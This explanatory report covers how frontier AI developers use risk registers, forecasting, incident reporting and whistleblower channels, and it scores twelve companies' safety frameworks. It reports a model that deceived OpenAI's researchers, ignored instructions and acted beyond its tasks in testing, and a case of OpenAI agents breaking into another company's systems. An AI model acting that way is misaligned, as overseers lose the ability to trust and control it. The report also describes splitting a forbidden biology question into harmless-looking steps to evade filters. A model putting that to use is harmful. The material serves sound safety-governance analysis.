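# Risk registers, forecasting, incident reporting and whistleblower protection at frontier AI developers

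## The four practices and how they reached AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on computer networks, or AI systems that escape human control. Much of their approach comes from industries that have managed dangerous technology for longer. Four of the practices they have begun to adopt are risk registers, calibrated forecasting, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

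In the older industries, these practices are part of a safety management system, which is an organisation's standing set of roles, records and routines for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work.

### The safety management cycle

*Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026), a page from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines such a system as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach to managing safety risk" and making sure that controls are effective. A companion FAA page, *Safety Management System*, divides the core of the work into two linked processes, risk management and assurance. In risk management, people describe the system, identify its hazards, analyse and assess the risk, and control it. Assurance starts once the system is running, when staff gather data from audits and employee reports, analyse it, and correct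 what has gone wrong. If the data reveals a new hazard or an ineffective control, they return to the start of risk management.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a similar cycle for general-purpose AI. Organisations identify hazards, analyse and evaluate the risks, apply controls, monitor, learn and revise. Governance connects these steps by setting out who is responsible and who oversees whom.

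The standards behind this cycle define "risk" in two ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general standard ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company using the broader ISO 31000 definition would also count a late product launch as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety guide, and "risk" has its narrower meaning from here on.

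Each of the four practices has its own place in the cycle.

- **A risk register** is a maintained record of identified risks, each with its priority, its controls, a review date and a risk owner, the named person who answers for it. It holds what the organisation already knows.
- **Forecasting** estimates what is coming: how likely a harm is, or how soon a model will gain a dangerous ability. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance, about one in five occurs.
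- **Incident reporting** captures what went wrong. An incident is an event in which an AI system or its handling caused harm or breached a safety or security limit; a near miss could have caused harm but did not.
- **Protected reporting** carries what management has missed or ignored. Staff raise a concern, inside or outside the company, through a route that shields them from retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion and loss of equity.

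AI developers have to rely on forecasting more than most industries do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, notes that nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on the historical failure rates of components. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and when developers do use numbers, they often get them by consulting experts. At least one major survey of the field, by Ziosi and colleagues, gives the other three practices less attention. It covers risk management stage by stage but leaves out recording and reporting, monitoring and review, and communication, to keep the task manageable. Risk registers, incident reports and staff concerns fall largely within those activities.

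### One hazard through all four

Suppose a developer's model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and the company has added a filter to block such requests. Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get around safeguards by breaking a request into smaller steps. The hazard is that someone splits a forbidden question into many harmless-looking ones.

The safety team of this invented company enters the hazard in its register as a high priority, names the head of safeguards as risk owner and lists two controls: the filter, which checks each message, and a monitor, which looks for suspicious patterns across a whole account. The team also records the residual risk (the risk that remains with both controls in place) and sets a review date three months away.

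The company's forecasters then estimate a 15 per cent chance that an external evaluator, an independent organisation that the company lets test its models, will extract a full set of instructions in this way within six months. They also estimate a 60 per cent chance that the next model will be markedly better at biology. The risk owner brings the review forward because the stronger controls have to be ready before the next model is.

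In the second month, the monitor flags an account whose user has already obtained most of the steps, and staff close it before the user gets the rest. Nobody has been harmed, so this is a near miss. The incident report shows that the monitor took nine days to flag the account. The team shortens the delay and updates the risk register, and the forecasters raise their estimate from 15 per cent. Other developers, whose filters may have the same weakness, learn about the near miss only if the report leaves the company.

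As a launch deadline approaches, a manager switches the monitor off for the largest customers because it slows the product down. The register still lists it as a working control. An engineer notices and objects, but is told the fix will come after the launch. Nothing else in the system is likely to catch this, because the register is wrong, the forecasts rely on it, and a monitor that is off raises no alarm for anyone to report. The engineer needs a way to bypass the manager and reach a safety officer, the board or a regulator, and some assurance that using it will not end their career.

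### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

The systems that count as "frontier" change as AI improves. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Laws use thresholds of computing power or revenue, which vary from law to law.

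A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed within months with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

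Most frameworks use "if-then" commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability or comes close, the developer must add safeguards and tighten security. It then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a separate threshold.

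Governments took up the idea almost at once. In October 2023, just before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out nine processes that developers might adopt. It was a menu, and the government mandated none of it. The four practices were present in very different degrees:

| Practice | Treatment in the British paper of October 2023 |
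|---|---|
| Risk register | Recommended for physical, personnel and cyber security; no equivalent for the dangers of the models themselves, though the paper suggests named individuals should answer for key decisions |
| Forecasting | Expert forecasts are one input to risk assessment, alongside test results and evidence from earlier models |
| Incident reporting | Developers would report safety and security incidents and near misses to government, with the models involved, the harm done and how they could have avoided it |
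| Protected reporting | Not among the nine processes; the advice on personnel deals with insider risk, screening and monitoring |

Incident reporting was the most developed of the four practices. The paper even covered unreleased systems and events that nearly caused substantial harm. The absence of protected reporting is more striking because the paper also called for a clear way for outsiders to report a model's vulnerabilities.

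On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would keep below them. Each company also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all.

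The commitments don't explicitly name any of the four practices, but each could fit within them. Companies promised to assign roles and responsibilities, which a register with risk owners would do, and to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, which requires some kind of forecast. They also promised to encourage outsiders to find and report faults. For employees with concerns, there is only a general promise to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks".

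Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

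All twelve documents describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes a safety engineering technique for identifying hazards, found that the frameworks it examined mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic method. A risk register built on such a process can omit an important hazard even if it is well maintained.

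### Promised, carried out, effective

For each of these practices, a reader can ask whether the company has promised it, whether the company carries it out, and whether it reduces risk. A yes to one question does not answer the others, but public debate about AI safety often confuses them.

In version 2.2 of its framework, in force from May 2025, Anthropic promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy. Anybody could read that promise, but outsiders could not see whether employees used the process, or whether anyone acted on their reports, unless Anthropic disclosed it. The company did undertake to release some information on the reports periodically. It also promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year. Under the framework, that review would check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not what the procedures achieved, so even a perfect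 result would not show whether they made anyone safer.

The promises also change. METR's *Published company policies* lists five further versions of Anthropic's framework, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4, so any description of the company's promises needs a date. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

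Outsiders can usually assess only what a developer has promised, because the evidence for anything more is inside the company. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. These rarely show the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers let external evaluators see more, but usually under individual contracts whose terms are seldom public, and the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Scoring exercises such as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers all twelve documents, mainly measure what companies have written down.

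Some of this secrecy is justified. A full account of how the imagined user got past the biology filter would show others how to do the same. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive and would do disproportionate damage if disclosed. Companies were still expected to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publication alone cannot solve the problem and propose independent auditors with secure access to private records and staff. They define four levels of assurance for such audits. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

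It is hard to establish whether a practice reduces risk, even with full access. The harms that frameworks address are expected to be rare, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the controls worked. An auditor could confirm that an account monitor ran all year and still not know whether it had stopped anybody. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that current risk management works in practice, and attribute this partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They also cite a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

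Incident reports and protected whistleblower reports therefore help to correct the risk register and the forecasts inside the company. When they reach a regulator or the public, they are also among the few sources that can show a gap between a framework and what staff do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that whistleblowers can reveal misconduct and systemic risks. Both kinds of report depend on someone being willing to make them, and the company whose conduct is in question often controls what happens to that person.

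## Risk registers and the audit of twelve companies' frameworks

A risk register can be as simple as a spreadsheet with one row for each risk. How much it helps depends on how specific the rows are and whether anybody acts on them.

### A worked register entry

The table below fills in one row for the invented company with the biology filter. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
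| Scenario | A user with some laboratory training splits up a question about growing a dangerous pathogen and assembles the answers into a full set of instructions |
| Risk owner | Head of safeguards |
| Likelihood without controls | 0.4 successful users a year (two every five years) |
| Severity | 20 expected deaths per successful user: a 1 in 500 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people |
| Controls | A filter on each message, which stops half of all attempts; a monitor on whole accounts, which stops three-quarters of the rest |
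| Residual risk | 0.05 successful users a year (one every twenty years), or 1 expected death a year |
| Warning indicators | The next model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting; the number of days the monitor takes to flag a test account |
| Trigger for action | If the model scores above 70 per cent, the monitor must flag test accounts within two days, or the company does not release the model |
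| Review date | In three months, or as soon as an indicator crosses its limit |

The scenario describes a single route to harm. "Biological weapons" would be too broad an entry, because nobody could estimate its likelihood or say which control deals with it.

The size of the risk is its likelihood times its severity. Without controls, 0.4 successful users a year times 20 expected deaths per successful user is 8 expected deaths a year. The filter lets half of the attempts through, and the monitor misses a quarter of those. That leaves 0.4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.05 successful users a year, or 0.05 × 20 = 1 expected death a year. The register should record the component estimates as well as the product, because "1 expected death a year" here means a 1 in 10,000 chance, each year, of 10,000 deaths.

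This arithmetic assumes that the two controls fail independently. A user who knows how to beat the filter may also know to spread the questions over several accounts, and then the monitor would stop fewer than three-quarters of them. The arithmetic also assumes that both controls are running. If a manager switched the monitor off for every customer, expected deaths would rise to 4 a year, but the register would still show 1.

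The first warning indicator tracks the danger, the second tracks a control, and the trigger connects them. The company writes down the trigger before it knows how the next model will score, while no launch date depends on that score.

### SaferAI's method for filling the register

In February 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for producing entries like this one. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends that developers keep a constantly updated register that all employees can consult. Each entry would give the risk owner, the level of risk before and after controls for the company's riskiest model, the indicators, the state of the controls, and an action plan with deadlines and resources.

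Developers would look for risks in three ways. They would start from published lists of AI risks, and could leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. They would then run open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack the model without predefined dangers in mind, to find risks the lists missed. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. Such a model might help with a biological weapon by using material the user supplies, even if it learned nothing dangerous in training. Finally, developers would map each risk as a chain of steps from the model's ability to the harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees, which run forward from a first event to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from a failure to its causes.

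The next element is the risk tolerance, the level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would prefer to express it as probability times severity over a period of time. They cite civil aviation, where the FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer could set a maximum probability for a scenario, such as a 10 per cent chance a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that stated one explicitly. A developer's choice of safeguards still implies a tolerance, but most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

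The risk tolerance is too abstract for daily use, so developers would translate it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Each threshold for a risk indicator has a matching threshold for a control indicator. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, requires "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

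Any two of tolerance, danger and control determine the third. Suppose the invented company's tolerance is 1 expected death a year, and its next model would raise the number of successful users without controls from 0.4 to 0.8 a year. The controls now stop seven-eighths of attempts, and they would have to stop fifteen-sixteenths to stay within the tolerance. If the company cannot achieve that, SaferAI's method requires it to pause development until it can. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice the main thing they can adjust is how capable the model is.

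The weak point is the link between test scores and real-world harm. The authors suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds, to establish which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still hard to establish with current methods. A register could therefore contain precise thresholds that rest on very uncertain judgements, which is one reason to check forecasts against events.

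The method also separates roles. Senior managers own the risks and make the decisions, while a chief risk officer runs the process and challenges them but owns no risk. The board oversees both, and internal auditors report to it directly. Most of the work would happen before the final training run, partly because good safeguards take time to build and partly because the pressure to release is weaker then.

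### Scores that rank risks in the wrong order

Many organisations avoid probabilities altogether. They score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two, and place the result on a coloured grid. The objection to this is arithmetical. Suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase, as in this invented comparison:

| Risk | Likelihood per year | Severity | Grid score | Expected deaths a year |
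|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool gives hospitals wrong drug doses | 1 in 1,000 (score 2) | 100 deaths (score 3) | 6 | 0.1 |
| A model helps somebody start an epidemic | 1 in 10,000 (score 1) | 10,000 deaths (score 5) | 5 | 1 |

The grid ranks the dosing fault above the epidemic, although the epidemic is ten times the risk. Each one-point increase in a score represents a multiplication of the underlying quantity, so multiplying two scores does not give the product of the quantities. This error ranks rare catastrophes too low, and those are the risks that safety frameworks address. A grid also hides differences between risks in the same cell. If each score covers a tenfold range, two risks with identical scores can differ almost a hundredfold.

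The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a scoring formula of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying three numbers. The first is frequency, from 1 to 4. The second, severity, is the sum of scores for how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. The third is the sum of scores for how hard the hazard is to detect and how hard it is to predict. Severity leaves out how many people the hazard would hurt, so a hazard of very low probability can't score above 16, however many people it might kill. A shopping assistant that often and irreversibly deletes customers' saved lists would score 24, even if the fault were easy to detect.

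NVIDIA's template for documenting a risk also shows that a residual score can hide strong assumptions about how well controls work. In its example, a disinformation hazard scores 49 at first and 5 after three controls: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests, and watermarking the output. No combination of the published scores gives 49; the nearest is 48. To get from 48 to 5 with those controls, blocking prompts would have to reduce the hazard's frequency from the highest of the four levels to the lowest.

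Simkin and colleagues defend scoring by arguing that people perceive risks differently, so the exact size of any one risk offers little insight, and comparing risks across models and types is more useful. But the multiplication makes those comparisons unreliable. A better defence is that nobody can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance for most AI hazards, and a rough score doesn't imply that they can. Even so, a company could express the same doubt as a range of probabilities, which others could then challenge.

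The company can fix this in two simple ways. If each step stands for a tenfold increase, it can add the scores instead of multiplying them. The dosing fault then gets 5 and the epidemic 6, which is the right order. Or it can send every risk of the highest severity to senior review, whatever its total. Somewhat similarly, NVIDIA first rates products on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating decides which of five categories a product falls into. Any frontier model would fall into the top category and need approval from an independent committee, though NVIDIA said in August 2025 that it was not developing one. With such safeguards, a grid is a reasonable way to decide what to examine first, but a poor basis for deciding that a risk is acceptable.

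### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

SaferAI then turned its method into a marking scheme and applied it to all twelve published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, uses 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the assessors gave a score, their reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. A score of 0 per cent means that the framework does not mention the practice, 50 per cent that it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 per cent that it leaves almost no room for improvement. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

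The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
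| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

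The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. The assessors suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks, airlines or nuclear operators but mostly have not. In analysis and evaluation, the imaginary company would score only 39 per cent, possibly because some methods do not yet exist.

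The best single result across the industry concerns how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve score 50 per cent or more for a defined procedure. The worst results include several near-total blanks:

- Nine companies score zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three score 10 per cent or less.
- None expresses its risk tolerance as probability times severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability that it would accept.
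- None promises to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference.
- On measures against loss of control over an AI system, the median is 6 per cent.

Four of the 65 criteria are most relevant to risk registers and the people who keep them accurate. None of the 65 explicitly requires a register, although SaferAI recommends one in its own method. The closest criterion is having an established system for tracking and monitoring risks.

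| Developer | Tracking risks | Risk owners | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
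| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Microsoft leads on ownership because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the assessors could not tell whether this officer makes the risky decisions or challenges the people who do. NVIDIA leads on culture because it runs regular safety drills and interviews engineers about early warning signs. Anthropic and G42 score highest on speaking up because they have anonymous reporting channels. Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. OpenAI refers to a whistleblowing policy but does not promise protection from retaliation in its framework. Seven companies score 10 per cent or less.

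All of these marks are based on documents, so a company that does careful work but publishes little can score badly, while another can score well on promises it ignores. The assessors acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. They also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything.

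The ranking depends heavily on this choice. Meta finishes just ahead of Google DeepMind, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent because it also counts other evidence, such as safety research. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark goes to a company outside the five that the assessors regard as leading in capability. The leaders may be able to learn from those companies, or those companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because they rarely have to act on them with their current models. SaferAI also has a stake in the results, because it wrote the benchmark and helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessors disclose this.

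The low totals are therefore evidence that outsiders cannot use the frameworks to predict what most of these companies would do, but only weak evidence that developers manage risk badly.

### Registers and capability thresholds

According to the assessors, no company's framework describes a complete register, though several contain parts of one. NVIDIA comes closest, with a repository of potential hazards built from consultations, market data and public incident databases. Its template row lists the hazard, its source, the controls and the residual risk, but has no column for an owner or a review date. Microsoft's framework does include owners. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high. OpenAI's score of 75 per cent for tracking is based on its tests of dangerous capabilities, which would supply information for a register but are not one. Any of these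 companies may keep a full register privately. Signatories to the European code of practice have a reason to, since it requires them to assign and document ownership of systemic risks (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025).

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds instead. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. One threshold for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained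 for several months.

A risk register covers every known risk, including those unrelated to a new model, and tracks each one over time, while a threshold is used only to determine whether a particular model is now capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

Thresholds arguably suit frontier AI better than risk registers do. Older industries improved their risk estimates by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be too large or irreversible to learn from in this way. A developer can test a model's abilities before release without estimating the yearly probability of an event that has never happened. Abilities can also change sharply from one model to the next, and a threshold requires a decision when they do, whereas an entry in a long register can wait for its next review. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors all separate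 manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, which is roughly what a threshold does.

The first argument against relying on thresholds is that a company can set them only for dangers it has already thought of, and the frameworks score almost nothing on finding new ones. Ziosi and colleagues similarly report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways in which people could misuse their systems. Risk can also rise while the model stays the same, because criminals become more skilled or better tools appear around it. Ten of the twelve companies score 10 per cent or less on watching for such changes. Safeguards can also become less effective, and half the companies score 10 per cent or less on checking that theirs still work. A risk register with an owner and a review date at least makes someone responsible for looking for these problems.

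Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep it from applying. In the framework that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without them. The companies have a serious argument for these provisions, since one developer holding back alone may not make the world much safer. But if every company ties its standards to those of the others, they can all become less careful.

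Risk registers and capability thresholds can be used together. In SaferAI's design, a capability threshold is the field in a register entry that triggers action. A company's framework has gaps when it includes the threshold but lacks the other fields.

### Revisions of 2026 and a shelved model

Thresholds also work only if the company leaves them in place. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that two companies loosened their frameworks during 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had mentioned a doubling of the historical pace, but the new version mentions only a substantial acceleration. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether they reflected new knowledge or lower standards.

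Anthropic made a larger change more openly. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation, which lets outsiders argue with the decision. The assessors praised the openness, but their scores cover the earlier version. In July, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change and to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

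In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. According to the new document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the new one depends on legal thresholds of computing power. Anyone checking whether OpenAI has kept its commitments now has to work out which definition applies.

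In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI afterwards described its original Preparedness Framework, which dates largely from December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company had introduced new requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk. It had not said when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward.

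Two months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. This is a rare public case in which a developer's own assessment reportedly changed a release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in words quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal testing, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also attributes the decision to safety standards.

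This is better evidence than any framework score, because it concerns something a company did. The decision also had a downside for OpenAI, which, according to Gangwar, expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in tasks that the model handles without human help. But the downside was smaller than it might have been, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before. The explanation comes from the company itself and from press accounts of its internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether earlier models would have met it.

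The reported faults were more about the model's behaviour than its capabilities, so a threshold for hacking or biological skill might not have caught them. A register entry for "the model deceives its testers", with an owner, an indicator and a limit agreed in advance, is one way to make such a decision routine. It is not public whether OpenAI had a similar entry or its leaders decided case by case.

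## Forecasting AI risks and checking the forecasts

A risk register contains many forecasts. In the invented company's entry, they include the estimate of 0.4 successful users a year and the assumption that the filter stops half of all attempts. People who write down such numbers can compare them with what happens and learn how much to trust their next forecasts, though this is very hard to do for the most serious AI risks.

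### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 20 per cent chance, about four should happen. If ten happen, the forecaster's probabilities were almost certainly too low, because chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 300 such sets of forecasts.

A good forecaster is well calibrated and also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

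The Brier score rewards both skills. It is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. Here is the calculation for four forecasts, of which only the first event happened:

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
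| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Mean** | | **0.1375** |

Almost all of the penalty comes from the confident mistake in the second row. Even so, this forecaster did better than someone who knew only that one event in four would happen and forecast 0.25 each time. That person would have scored 0.1875.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can affect only the first term, a penalty for inaccuracy that is zero only when *q* equals *p*. An employee who changes a forecast to please a manager can therefore expect a worse score.

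### Why rare disasters resist scoring

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990, if the second is right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would now favour the lower one by only 52 to 48. It would take about 250 years without a catastrophe to make the odds ten to one.

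The Brier score barely distinguishes an accurate estimate of a rare risk from one that is ten times too high. If the true annual risk is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the error adds an expected penalty of (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, each year. The expected penalty for saying 60 per cent when the true risk is 50 per cent is more than a hundred times larger. In years without a disaster, forecasters giving either the 0.1 or the 1 per cent estimate would also score almost perfectly, because the answer is nearly always no. Logarithmic scores penalise a confident miss much more heavily, but that penalty applies only once the disaster has happened.

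### Forecasting the precursors

One remedy is to forecast events that happen more often and could lead to the disaster. The invented company could forecast the next model's score on the troubleshooting test, the number of near misses in the next quarter, and the chance that a control will be off for more than a day before anyone notices. Each forecast can be checked within months.

The company can also test some of the register's numbers directly. The entry assumes the account monitor misses a quarter of the users who get past the filter. If staff set up 40 test accounts that behave like such users, the monitor should miss about 10. If it misses 20, the residual risk is twice what the register shows.

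Control failures deserve separate forecasts because a company may discover them late. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If its staff had estimated the chance of an undetected gap every quarter, this episode would have tested their estimates.

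Forecasts of precursors can't be used to check the last step of the risk estimate. The register entry gives each successful user a 1 in 500 chance of killing 10,000 people, and no event happens often enough to test that figure. A forecaster with an excellent record on test scores could still be badly wrong about how they translate into deaths. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, similarly concludes that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are most useful for showing that a capability exists and much less useful for estimating how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow.

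### Biological risk: one forecast too slow, another too fast

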